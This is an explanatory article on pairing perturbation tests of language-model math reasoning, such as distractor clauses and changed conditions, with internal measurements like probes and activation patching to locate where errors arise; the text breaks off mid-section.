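# Combining perturbation tests with internal analysis of language model reasoning

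## What does a perturbation test show, and what does it leave open?

In a perturbation test, a researcher takes a problem that a language model (a program trained to continue text) can solve, makes one small, controlled change, and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Replacing kiwis with pears in a word problem should leave the answer the same, while increasing a number should change the answer accordingly. Many models with high scores on standard exams have failed such tests. The failure alone doesn't reveal the cause, since the model may have misread the problem, chosen the wrong operations or made an arithmetic error. Since about 2025, researchers have therefore paired perturbation tests with measurements of the activity inside the model.

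### Word problems and six ways to change them

Most of this research uses arithmetic word problems. The standard collection is GSM8K (short for "grade school math"), which *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an OpenAI paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), introduced. It contains about 8,500 problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally, so each person eats six. Such problems suit perturbation testing because each has a single number as its answer, and a researcher can work out exactly how a given edit should affect that number.

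The following sections use an example from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). In its plain form, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? He picks 88 on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Here is the same problem under six kinds of perturbation.

| Perturbation | The kiwi problem after the change | Correct answer |
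|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | Mia picks 31 pears on Friday, 40 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday | 133 |
| Rewording | Sunday's harvest is twice Friday's; Friday's came to 44 kiwis and Saturday's to 58 | 190 |
| Distractor clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| Extra step | Oliver then gives half of his kiwis to a neighbour | 95 |
| Deleted premise | The text no longer gives Friday's number | None; the model should point out the gap |
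| Changed condition | On Sunday he picks enough kiwis to double his harvest so far | 204 |

A model that had just memorised "190" would pass the tests that use rewording or a distractor clause (an added statement that doesn't affect the correct answer) but fail the other four, which is one reason to use several kinds of test.

A changed condition can make the familiar solution wrong while leaving the text almost the same. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a set of such problems from high-school competition questions. In one of the original questions, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a fixed order and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,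 an Anthropic model from 2024, answered the altered version correctly in half of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

### Irrelevant sentences and the charge of pattern matching

Of the perturbations considered here, the distractor clause has been studied the longest. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy problems from GSM8K. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The answer is 24, and it is still 24 when the added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times her age. The team tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems that a given prompting method solved in their original form, it still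 solved no more than 18% under every type of irrelevant sentence.

That measure is strict, since one miss on any variant counts against the whole problem. In the same experiments, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised the scores. When the researchers drew 20 solutions per problem instead of one, those solutions included the correct answer in as many as 99.7% of cases. So these models could usually produce the right solution, but they did not do so reliably.

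Mirzadeh's team at Apple tested this more systematically by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, filling each template 50 times, and running 25 models on the resulting questions. Changing the names affected the models' results a little, and changing the numbers affected them somewhat more. Adding steps hurt performance even more. When the questions included two extra clauses needed for the solution, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o (OpenAI's main model in 2024) and from 80.7% to 37.5% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini.

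The paper's best-known variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a distractor clause to each problem. It is named after the programmer's "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. In the kiwi problem, the added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, which is the source of the headline figure of a 65% drop (in percentage points). GPT-4o fell from 95.2% to 63.1%. Even o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, fell from 94.9% to 77.4%.

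The team concluded that the models do not reason formally. They argue that a model matches the question to solution steps like those in its training data and turns statements into operations without understanding them, such as multiplying for "discount" and subtracting for "smaller". As evidence, they report that putting eight worked solutions to the same question in the prompt did little to help several of the models, although some weaker models improved a good deal.

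The evidence for this conclusion is weakest where only the names and numbers change. Critics argued that many of those drops fall within statistical noise. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Another objection is that their templates produce somewhat more three-digit answers than the original problems. Neither objection explains much of a fall of 30 or 60 points on GSM-NoOp. But even a fall that large doesn't establish "pattern matching", which is a claim about how a model produces an answer, because the experiment recorded only answers and the text that led up to them. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of children and even of some adults, and few would conclude that those people cannot reason.

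Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest on models from 2026, each used a Claude model to draft new distractor clauses. Scores on different versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

### How models do in 2026

The strongest models of 2026 solve grade-school word problems easily, and mostly still do after the problems are edited. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, none of them the latest by the end of the year, and found that accuracy was on average 2.36 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. For GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, the drop was 1.28 points.

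Distractors have also become much less effective, at least on this material. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. OpenAI's o4-mini, which works through a problem at length before it replies, scored 0.98 on the original questions and 0.97 on the padded ones, under a measure that gives heavier edits more weight. The older gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. All four models in the study flagged a deleted premise in 92% to 95% of cases, but three of them flagged an impossible premise in only 7% or 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a numerical answer.

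Models reach their limits on these tests sooner outside grade-school arithmetic. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to graduate economics questions and tested 38 models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and models that reason by default lost as much as models with no reasoning mode. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the layout of competition mathematics problems, for instance by running the text vertically. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Tests of this sort measure the ability to decipher text as much as mathematical ability, so they are weaker evidence about distractor clauses than the size of the drops suggests. Altered versions of well-known riddles also still mislead some 2026 models, as a separate section discusses.

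Smaller models still do worse when simple problems are perturbed, some much more than others. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B solved 74.5% of a set of mathematics problems with one distractor and 44.0% with fifty, while Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), changing names and numbers lowered three small models' scores by 0.7 to 4.6 points.

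These smaller models matter here because researchers can look inside them. Measuring a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, the numbers set during training, and the companies behind the strongest models keep those private. Most internal studies therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Qu and Gomes, for example, use models with 9, 14 and 70 billion. Findings about models' internal activity thus come from less capable models and may not hold for the strongest ones.

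### What there is to measure inside a model

Nearly all of these models are transformers. Such a model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.3-70B).

At every token position the vector carries on from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If x stands for the vector at one position, a layer does roughly this:

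x → x + (output of the attention heads) → x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP layer)

Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "double" in the kiwi problem, a head can read information from "Friday" and "44" and write it into the residual stream there. Each layer has many heads, and they read only from the current and earlier positions, so the clause about small kiwis cannot affect the vectors at words that come before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

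The last step lets the model use its own text as working space. If it writes out its reasoning before the answer, which is called chain of thought, every token it writes becomes input for the tokens after it. The model can then look up "Sunday: 88" in its text instead of having to keep it in the residual stream at one position. This can improve accuracy a lot. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to answer without intermediate steps, its score on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Writing out the reasoning also means that an error may arise either within a single pass through the layers or in the written text, where later steps then build on it.

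### Four accounts of a wrong answer

In the solution that led to 185, o1-mini's written steps subtract five kiwis from Sunday's total for being smaller than average, leaving 83 for the day. The text shows the error clearly, but the model could have produced that text in at least two different ways.

The error may be a *recognition failure*, meaning that the model's internal state represents a different problem from the one posed. In that case, "smaller than average" has turned into something like "unfit to count", and 185 is the correct answer to the problem the model represents, in which Oliver loses five kiwis.

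The error may instead be a *planning failure*, in which the model represents the problem correctly but chooses the wrong operations. The internal state would represent that five of the 88 kiwis are small and that all 88 are kiwis. The model would still subtract five, perhaps because a phrase like "but five of them" late in a problem so often signals subtraction in the training data. Mirzadeh's team suggest a cause of this kind, but their phrase about failing to understand concepts fits the first account just as well.

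An *execution failure*, in which the model chooses the right operations but applies them to the wrong numbers or miscalculates, would normally look different. If the model doubled Saturday's 58 instead of Friday's 44, it would get 44 + 58 + 116 = 218. If it set up 44 + 58 + 88 correctly but carried 1 instead of 2, it would get 180.

In an *expression failure*, the model represents the right conclusion internally but does not give it in its reply. On the kiwi problem, it would represent 190 internally but answer 185. A deleted premise gives a clearer example. With Friday's number removed, the model would represent internally that the number is missing but still give a total, as if the exercise required one.

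Qu and Gomes trace GSM-NoOp failures through the layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They start from psychological accounts of how people solve word problems, in which a solver pictures the situation, selects a plan and then calculates. They split this last step, execution, into inserting the numbers and doing the calculation.

Behaviour alone can narrow down the possible explanations for a drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that one model, Gemma2-9b-it, wrote in its solutions, and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 97.1% on the version with two extra clauses. Arithmetic errors therefore cannot explain much of the accuracy that model lost on the longer problems. But a single perturbation can cause several kinds of error. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that irrelevant context affected both models' reasoning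 paths and their arithmetic accuracy.

Answers help much less in distinguishing a failure of recognition from a failure of planning. Suppose a researcher writes a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. In one, five kiwis were smaller than average, and in the other, five were rotten and Oliver threw them away. The correct answers are 190 and 185. A model that answers 185 to both has failed to act on the difference, but its answers don't show whether it recognized the difference. Asking it directly whether small kiwis count doesn't settle this either, because a correct reply shows only what the model can work out when a question points to the issue, which the original problem didn't do.

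Reading the written solutions doesn't establish why the model failed either. Singh and colleagues sorted their models' errors by hand into types, including constraints dropped at the last step and small changes of wording that seemed to trigger the wrong solution template. They leave the internal causes to future work. But the two explanations for the answer 185 do imply different internal states. If recognition failed, the residual stream after the clause about small kiwis should resemble the one after the clause about rotten kiwis. If planning failed, the two should differ in the relevant respect, but the model should still subtract five.

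## How is a changed problem paired with a measurement inside the model?

A researcher runs the model on two prompts, one with the clause about small kiwis and one with the clause about rotten ones, and saves the residual stream at every token position and layer. The researcher can then compare what the model represents after each clause, for instance by checking whether a simple classifier can tell the saved states apart. They can also copy a state from the first run into the second and see whether the answer changes. Most of the internal studies discussed below follow this design. They differ mainly in how they build the pair of prompts and what they do with the saved states.

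### Building the pair

An activation patching experiment can only detect what differs between its two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the other prompt names the Louvre instead, the experiment finds the states related to the landmark. If the other prompt is the same sentence in Italian, it finds the states related to the language. Neither comparison detects what the two prompts share, such as being about a place.

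A researcher can change either the operation or the numbers in a word problem. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, wrote pairs of both kinds. In one pair, someone with 5 items either "buys" 3 more and has 8, or "eats" 3 and has 2. Other pairs keep the operation but change the numbers from 5 and 3 to 11 and 7. If an internal state differs between "buys" and "eats" but not when the numbers change, it carries information about the operation rather than the numbers.

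Exchanging states also requires the two prompts to line up token by token. If one prompt is longer, the state copied from position 30 may belong to a different word than the one at position 30 in the other prompt. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how models handle drug names, therefore keeps only prompts with identical token lengths. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) can't do this because the dates and sums of money in its prompts take different numbers of tokens, so it uses the fixed headings in each prompt as anchors and matches the positions between them.

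Some early experiments added random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method with swapping in a similar word on a factual-recall task. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that no real text would produce, and they recommend the swap.

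### Why the added text needs a control

A distractor clause makes a problem longer and usually adds a number, and either change might lower accuracy even if the clause weren't misleading. Comparing the plain problem with the distracted one wouldn't separate these effects from the effect of the misleading content. Qu and Gomes separate them with a neutral "filler" clause, which has the same number as the distractor but no apparent bearing on the calculation. They add words such as "indeed" to the shorter prompt until the lengths match. In a stricter version, the filler has no digits.

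When it wrote out its reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.0% of the plain problems, 94.1% with the digit-free filler, 89.8% with the filler containing a number, and 78.0% with the distractor. The extra length lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, the stray number by about four more, and the content of the distractor clause by about another twelve. Comparing the distractor with the filler containing a number isolates the effect of the clause's content.

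Qu and Gomes need a different control when they study the choice of operations. Their longer problems contain one extra clause that calls for one extra step, so the plain version is shorter as well as simpler. They pad the plain version with a clause of equal length that requires no calculation. In the kiwi problem, "Oliver then gives half of his kiwis to a neighbour" might be paired with "Oliver then has a long, friendly chat with a neighbour". The padding lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The pairs are still not perfectly minimal, because the two clauses use different words, which will also make the model's internal states differ. Averaging over many stories and wordings reduces this problem.

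### Six tools

The tools fall into two groups, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls observational and interventional. Observational tools show what information is present without changing the computation, while interventional tools change an internal state to test whether the output depends on it.

| Tool | What the researcher does | Question it addresses | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
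| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on saved states | Can this quantity be read from the state? | Observational |
| Logit lens | Converts an intermediate state into next-token probabilities | Which tokens does the state already favour? | Observational |
| Direct logit attribution | Calculates how much one component adds to a token's score | Which components push directly towards this answer? | Observational |
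| Activation patching | Copies a state from one run into another | Does this state carry the difference between the prompts? | Interventional |
| Ablation | Switches a component off | Does the behaviour depend on this component? | Interventional |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to a state | Does a push in this direction change the behaviour? | Interventional |

**Linear probe.** If h is the vector at one position and layer, a probe calculates

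score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when, say, the problem calls for subtraction and low when it doesn't. The researcher then tests the probe on problems it has not seen. Qu and Gomes keep all versions of a story on the same side of the split between training and test problems, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the story. Success shows that the information is in the state, although the model may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews probing and its weaknesses.

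**Logit lens.** To turn its final vector into next-token probabilities, a model multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, which gives every token a raw score (a logit), and then applies a function called softmax. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W_U · h at layer l)

In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, "France" is the top token for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and "Paris" is third. Researchers can look for the first layer at which the top tokens differ between the two prompts in a minimal pair. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) does this for reworded problems.

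The lens misses information that the state doesn't hold as a likely next word. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. Even in most of the urgent cases that the model went on to flag, words such as "emergency" never came near the top of the lens's ranking. Yet a probe on the model's states separated urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly. Researchers using only the lens might have concluded that the model did not represent the danger.

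**Direct logit attribution.** Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a token's logit is therefore also a sum, and each component's share of it is

contribution to token t = (row of W_U for t) · (output of the component)

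Suppose one head's output contributes 0.9 to the correct answer, "190", and 1.5 to the wrong answer, "185". The difference of 0.6 is in favour of the wrong answer. *For What Reason?* (2026) uses differences of this kind to compare the answers "able" and "unable". Qu and Gomes narrow the calculation to what a head reads from the distractor clause. The method measures only direct contributions, so a head that changes the answer by feeding a later layer can get a score near zero.

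In **activation patching**, the researcher copies a saved state from the *source* run into the *target* run at the same layer and position, then lets the target run continue. If the answer moves towards the source's answer, the copied state carried information that matters to the output. The state can be the whole residual stream at some positions or the output of a single attention head. Testing every component takes many runs, so *For What Reason?* also uses attribution patching, a faster approximation that estimates the effects from gradients.

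In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside the model. The experiment also needs a control, such as ablating an equal number of randomly chosen heads, because any large enough disruption will hurt performance.

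A null result can also mislead, because an ablation without effect doesn't prove that a component normally does nothing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, works out that "Mary" comes next in sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In this explanation, "name mover" heads play a central part by copying the right name to the end. When *MURANO* (2026) replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages, the model's preference for the right name barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.52 in logits. One possible reason is that other heads took over, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as backup behaviour.

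**Steering.** The researcher adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream:

h → h + α · v

A common choice for v is the average difference between states from two groups of prompts. Basu and colleagues used the difference between urgent cases that Qwen had caught and those it had missed. At strength 1, this corrected 5 of 79 missed cases and made 5 of 65 correct ones wrong. A random direction of the same strength corrected 7, and without that comparison the result might have looked like a small success. At strength 10, the chosen direction corrected 19 and made 4 wrong. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when it isn't steered.

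A model's states can contain information that has little effect on its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's states into thousands of features and removed small sets of them. Removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for their influence on the model's output changed 13% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

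### Putting a number on a patch

Researchers usually report a patch's effect on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the same measurement, such as the log-probability of the correct answer (the natural logarithm of its probability, so 0 means certainty). Suppose it is −0.2 in the source run, −4.2 in the target run and −1.2 in the patched run. The effect is

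(−1.2 − (−4.2)) / (−0.2 − (−4.2)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

so the patch closes three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, 1 means that it brought the target run all the way to the source's level, and a negative value means that it pushed the target run further away. If the two unpatched runs hardly differ, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies noise. *What's in a Name?* avoids this by dropping prompts for which the gap in probability is 0.1 or less.

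The calculated effect also depends on the measurement. The three log-probabilities above correspond to probabilities of 82%, 1.5% and 30%, and using these in the formula gives the same patch an effect of only 0.36. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference between two answers' logits most, because components add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty. However, a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit, which increases the difference even if the right answer's logit hasn't risen.

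The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a successful run into a failed one tests whether the state is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, and copying from a failed run into a successful one tests whether the state is *necessary* to keep that answer. The two tests can give different results. If a model needs two heads to both work properly, repairing one in a failed run doesn't restore the answer because the other still fails, but corrupting one in a successful run is enough to lose it. If either head is enough on its own, repairing one restores the answer and corrupting one does no harm.

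### Reading the effect across layers

Researchers repeat the patch at every layer and plot the effects to find where in the network information moves. One common version overwrites the residual stream at all the question's tokens but not at later positions, including the final one, from which the model produces its answer.

At the earliest layers the effect is close to 1 almost by construction, because replacing every question state before the model has processed them amounts to giving it the other question. The effect falls in deeper layers because the final position has already collected the relevant information from the target's question. When Qu and Gomes copied states from padded problems into problems with an extra step, the effect stayed near 1 until about layer 22 of 80 and fell to 0.21 at layer 36. Most of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of problem therefore reached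 the final position between those layers.

If the researcher patches the final position instead, the curve normally rises from near 0 to near 1 as that position fills with information. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a state copied from a late layer includes the results of all the layers before it. A high value late in the curve therefore doesn't mean that the late layer computed the information. Patching only what one layer's attention heads or MLP add gives better evidence of where the computation happens.

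If the model writes out its reasoning, every new token passes through all the layers and reads the question again, so "already read" means read at an earlier layer, not earlier in the text. Cheng and colleagues avoid this repeated reading by having the model answer at once, but that lowers accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B solved only 24.1% of Qu and Gomes's plain problems when answering at once.

An odd curve can also come from a programming error. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), one small model showed an effect above 1 at every layer. The software stored that model's layers under a different name, so each patch inserted a nearly finished state from the end of the network. The study therefore left the model out of its interpretation.

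### The kiwi problem, step by step

The following experiment is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that the model has 80 layers and answers immediately, and that each word and each number is one token.

1. **Write the pair.** The target prompt is the kiwi problem with the clause "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", to which the model answers 185. In the source prompt, the clause is "with the number five printed on his old green shirt". Both clauses are ten words long and contain a five, and the correct answer to both prompts is 190.
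2. **Run the source prompt.** The model answers 190. The researcher saves the residual stream at every question token and layer and notes the log-probability of "190", which is −0.2.
3. **Run the target prompt.** The log-probability of "190" is −4.2.
4. **Patch one layer.** The researcher runs the target prompt again, overwrites the states of all the question's tokens at layer 28 with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. The log-probability is now −1.2, an effect of 0.75.
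5. **Repeat at other layers.** The results might look like this:

| Patched layer | Log-probability of "190" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.2 | 1.00 |
| 24 | −0.6 | 0.90 |
| 28 | −1.2 | 0.75 |
| 32 | −2.6 | 0.40 |
| 40 | −4.0 | 0.05 |

6. **Check the result.** The researcher copies in the opposite direction to see whether the distractor's states turn 190 into 185, and repeats the experiment with many other stories.

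The curve falls mainly between layers 24 and 40, so the final position receives the information it needs from the question in those layers. The error could still arise earlier. Suppose that by layer 8, the states at the clause's tokens already represented five kiwis as unfit to count. A patch at layer 10 would replace those faulty states with the harmless ones from the source prompt and restore the answer. The effect of patching would still fall only between layers 24 and 40, once the final position had received information from the faulty states.

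Suppose instead that the model correctly represents the clause as a remark about size, but heads between layers 24 and 40 wrongly turn it into a subtraction. A patch at layer 10 would restore the answer here too, because it removes the remark that those heads respond to. A recognition failure and a planning failure can therefore produce the same curve. To tell them apart, the researcher also needs the comparison with the rotten kiwis at the clause's own tokens before layer 24.

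## How can one tell that a model has computed an intermediate quantity?

A solver of the kiwi problem might first add Friday's 44 and Saturday's 58 to get 102, then go on to reach 190. If a model answers immediately, 102 never appears in its text, and the model may not have computed it. Whether it did matters for diagnosing execution failures, because a model that reached 102 and then mishandled it went wrong at a later step than one that added 44 and 58 incorrectly.

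Three claims about an intermediate quantity need separate evidence. It is *present* in an internal state if some method can recover it from that state. It is *computed* if the state contains the result itself, not just numbers from which a probe could calculate it. It is *used* if changing only that quantity changes the output.

### What probes have found

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a version of GPT-2 small from scratch on synthetic word problems so that they could control all of its training data. Each problem gives relations between quantities in shuffled order and asks for one of the quantities. Many of the others aren't needed to find it. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, finding Y requires X but not E. The solutions in the training data left out unnecessary steps like E, and the trained model almost always left them out too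 on problems of the same kind. The model must determine at some point that Y doesn't depend on E, and the team wanted to find out when.

The researchers trained probes for six properties of a quantity: whether it is necessary for the answer, whether it depends on another quantity, whether it has already been calculated in the solution, what its value is, whether the model could calculate it next, and whether it is both necessary and ready to calculate. To probe for one quantity, they cut the text off at a chosen point, appended the quantity's name and read the model's state there. They ran the same probes on an untrained model as a baseline.

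Before the model wrote anything, the probe could distinguish necessary from unnecessary quantities with more than 99% accuracy on problems of familiar length. The model's states also showed which quantities depended on which, even where this was irrelevant to the question. To provoke mistakes, the team replaced the final question with one about a different quantity. The solutions then sometimes included unnecessary steps, and in most of those cases the probe had classified the unneeded quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step. This looks like a planning failure that a researcher can detect in advance.

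Before the model began writing, the probes found a list of things to calculate. They read values only for quantities that the solution had already worked out in its text, so the study doesn't show that the model calculates anything it hasn't written. The team also didn't change the internal plan to see whether the solution would change.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for a value inside a model just before the model wrote it. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as "327+471=" and trained probes on its internal state at the equals sign. Some probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and others predicted the first digit of the true sum. Both kinds exceeded 90% accuracy in the last layers. The model's digit was wrong in half of the 800 examples, so a probe that only picked up the coming output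 would have been right about the true sum only about half the time.

A probe that placed the ten digits along a straight line failed. A circular probe, which projects the state onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit, did about as well as a small neural network. This fits the team's finding that the states for different digits form a rough circle in the deeper layers.

A probe for the true sum might do the addition itself, since the state also contains the numbers to be added. To check, the researchers read those numbers at layer 5 of 26, with 88% to 100% accuracy depending on the digit. The sum became readable only much deeper in the network, so the probe was probably not just adding. They think the probe is more likely to be sharpening partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into its output than reading a clean copy of the right answer.

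When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors based on this disagreement recognised errors with over 90% accuracy on plain additions and 80% to 90% on addition steps in GSM8K solutions. In one test on 685 such steps, a detector correctly flagged 178 errors and wrongly flagged 22 correct steps. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 11.8% of the errors, and most wordings of the request left all 22 correct steps intact. If every error were an expression failure, where the model computes the right sum but doesn't output it, one might expect a second attempt to succeed more often.

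### Do sub-answers exist before the written reasoning?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, asked whether a model works out a problem while reading it or only while writing its reasoning. Their main task has two steps:

a = k ± b, b = d₁ ± d₂

For example, given the problem "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", the model writes a chain of thought that restates the equations, works out the sub-answer B = 5, substitutes it into the first equation and ends with the answer A = 6.

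Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, token position and variable, and counted a value as available where a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the chain of thought reached 50.5% accuracy for the sub-answer and 17.9% for the answer. During the chain, both rose to nearly 100%. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Patching states in the written chain also changed the final answer much more often than patching states in the question. They conclude that models calculate sub-answers as they write.

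The team also tested a version with an irrelevant third equation, such as C = 4 + 5. The best probe for C reached 44% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy stayed well below the 90% mark in all nine models. The team suggests that the models may skip unnecessary calculations. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe's top prediction a few tokens earlier had often been the correct value.

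Results differ on other tasks. *MicroLens* (2026) examines a question about the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. In response to earlier results of this sort, Kudo and colleagues say that a model can answer such questions from memory, without a chain. That may well be right, but the 50.5% could still mean that the sub-answer is missing, partly formed or hard for a probe to read.

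### Why a probe's score is ambiguous in both directions

The simplest test case is a digit that the model only has to copy from the question. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made ten versions of each word problem, identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between the model's states on two versions at a later token must therefore come from that digit. Merin tested two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two "looped" ones, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B, which run the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that these extra passes serve as a hidden chain of thought.

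Merin compared two probes at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary probe sees one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe works on what remains of a version's state h after subtracting the average over all ten versions of the same question:

h − (h₀ + h₁ + … + h₉) / 10

The subtraction removes everything the ten versions share, such as the story and the wording. The minimal-pair probe was tested on kinds of problem absent from its training data. Its average accuracy in recovering the digit was 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the models and 0.92 to 0.97 in Ouro-1.4B, depending on the point in the network. The ordinary probe's accuracy was 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Training the ordinary probe on 45,249 different questions raised its best score to 0.52, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

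So the digit is present, but an ordinary probe mostly misses it because changing one digit moves the state only slightly. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation among the ten versions of a question is about 5% to 7% of the variation between different questions, and the digit's signal lies in directions along which questions already vary a lot. Ordinary probes do well on bare additions, where only the numbers change, which helps explain the high scores that Sun's team obtained. The minimal-pair probe can't replace an ordinary one because it needs the other versions of the question. It can test whether the digit is present, but it can't decode the digit from a single new prompt.

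Kudo's 90% threshold has the same problem. Merin repeated Kudo's probe on the two-step task and looked at d₁, a digit printed in the question. At the last prompt token, the probe read d₁ with an accuracy of 0.59, while minimal pairs recovered it perfectly. The threshold would therefore count d₁ as missing from a position it had certainly reached. For the same reason, the low score for the irrelevant C is weak evidence that C is missing.

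A high score is also ambiguous, because the probe may be calculating the value from traces of the inputs rather than reading a value the model calculated. Merin added a sentence about a nearby park with 43 benches to the word problems and varied either the number or the colour of the benches. At the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified the number with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy and the colour with 0.99 to 1.00, although changing the number almost never altered the first token of the answer. Every token that Merin varied left a trace the probe could detect.

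A probe can also succeed by using information visible in the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used an Ouro model's internal states 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether its final answer would be correct. The probe scored 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641, and a language model fine-tuned on the text did better than that classifier. Across different questions, the probe had no clear advantage over the best text-based predictor.

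### Four tests for a computed value

Merin's protocol starts with a candidate quantity, such as the sum a + b of any two digits a and b in a question. It varies both digits while keeping everything else fixed, then rules out simpler explanations one at a time.

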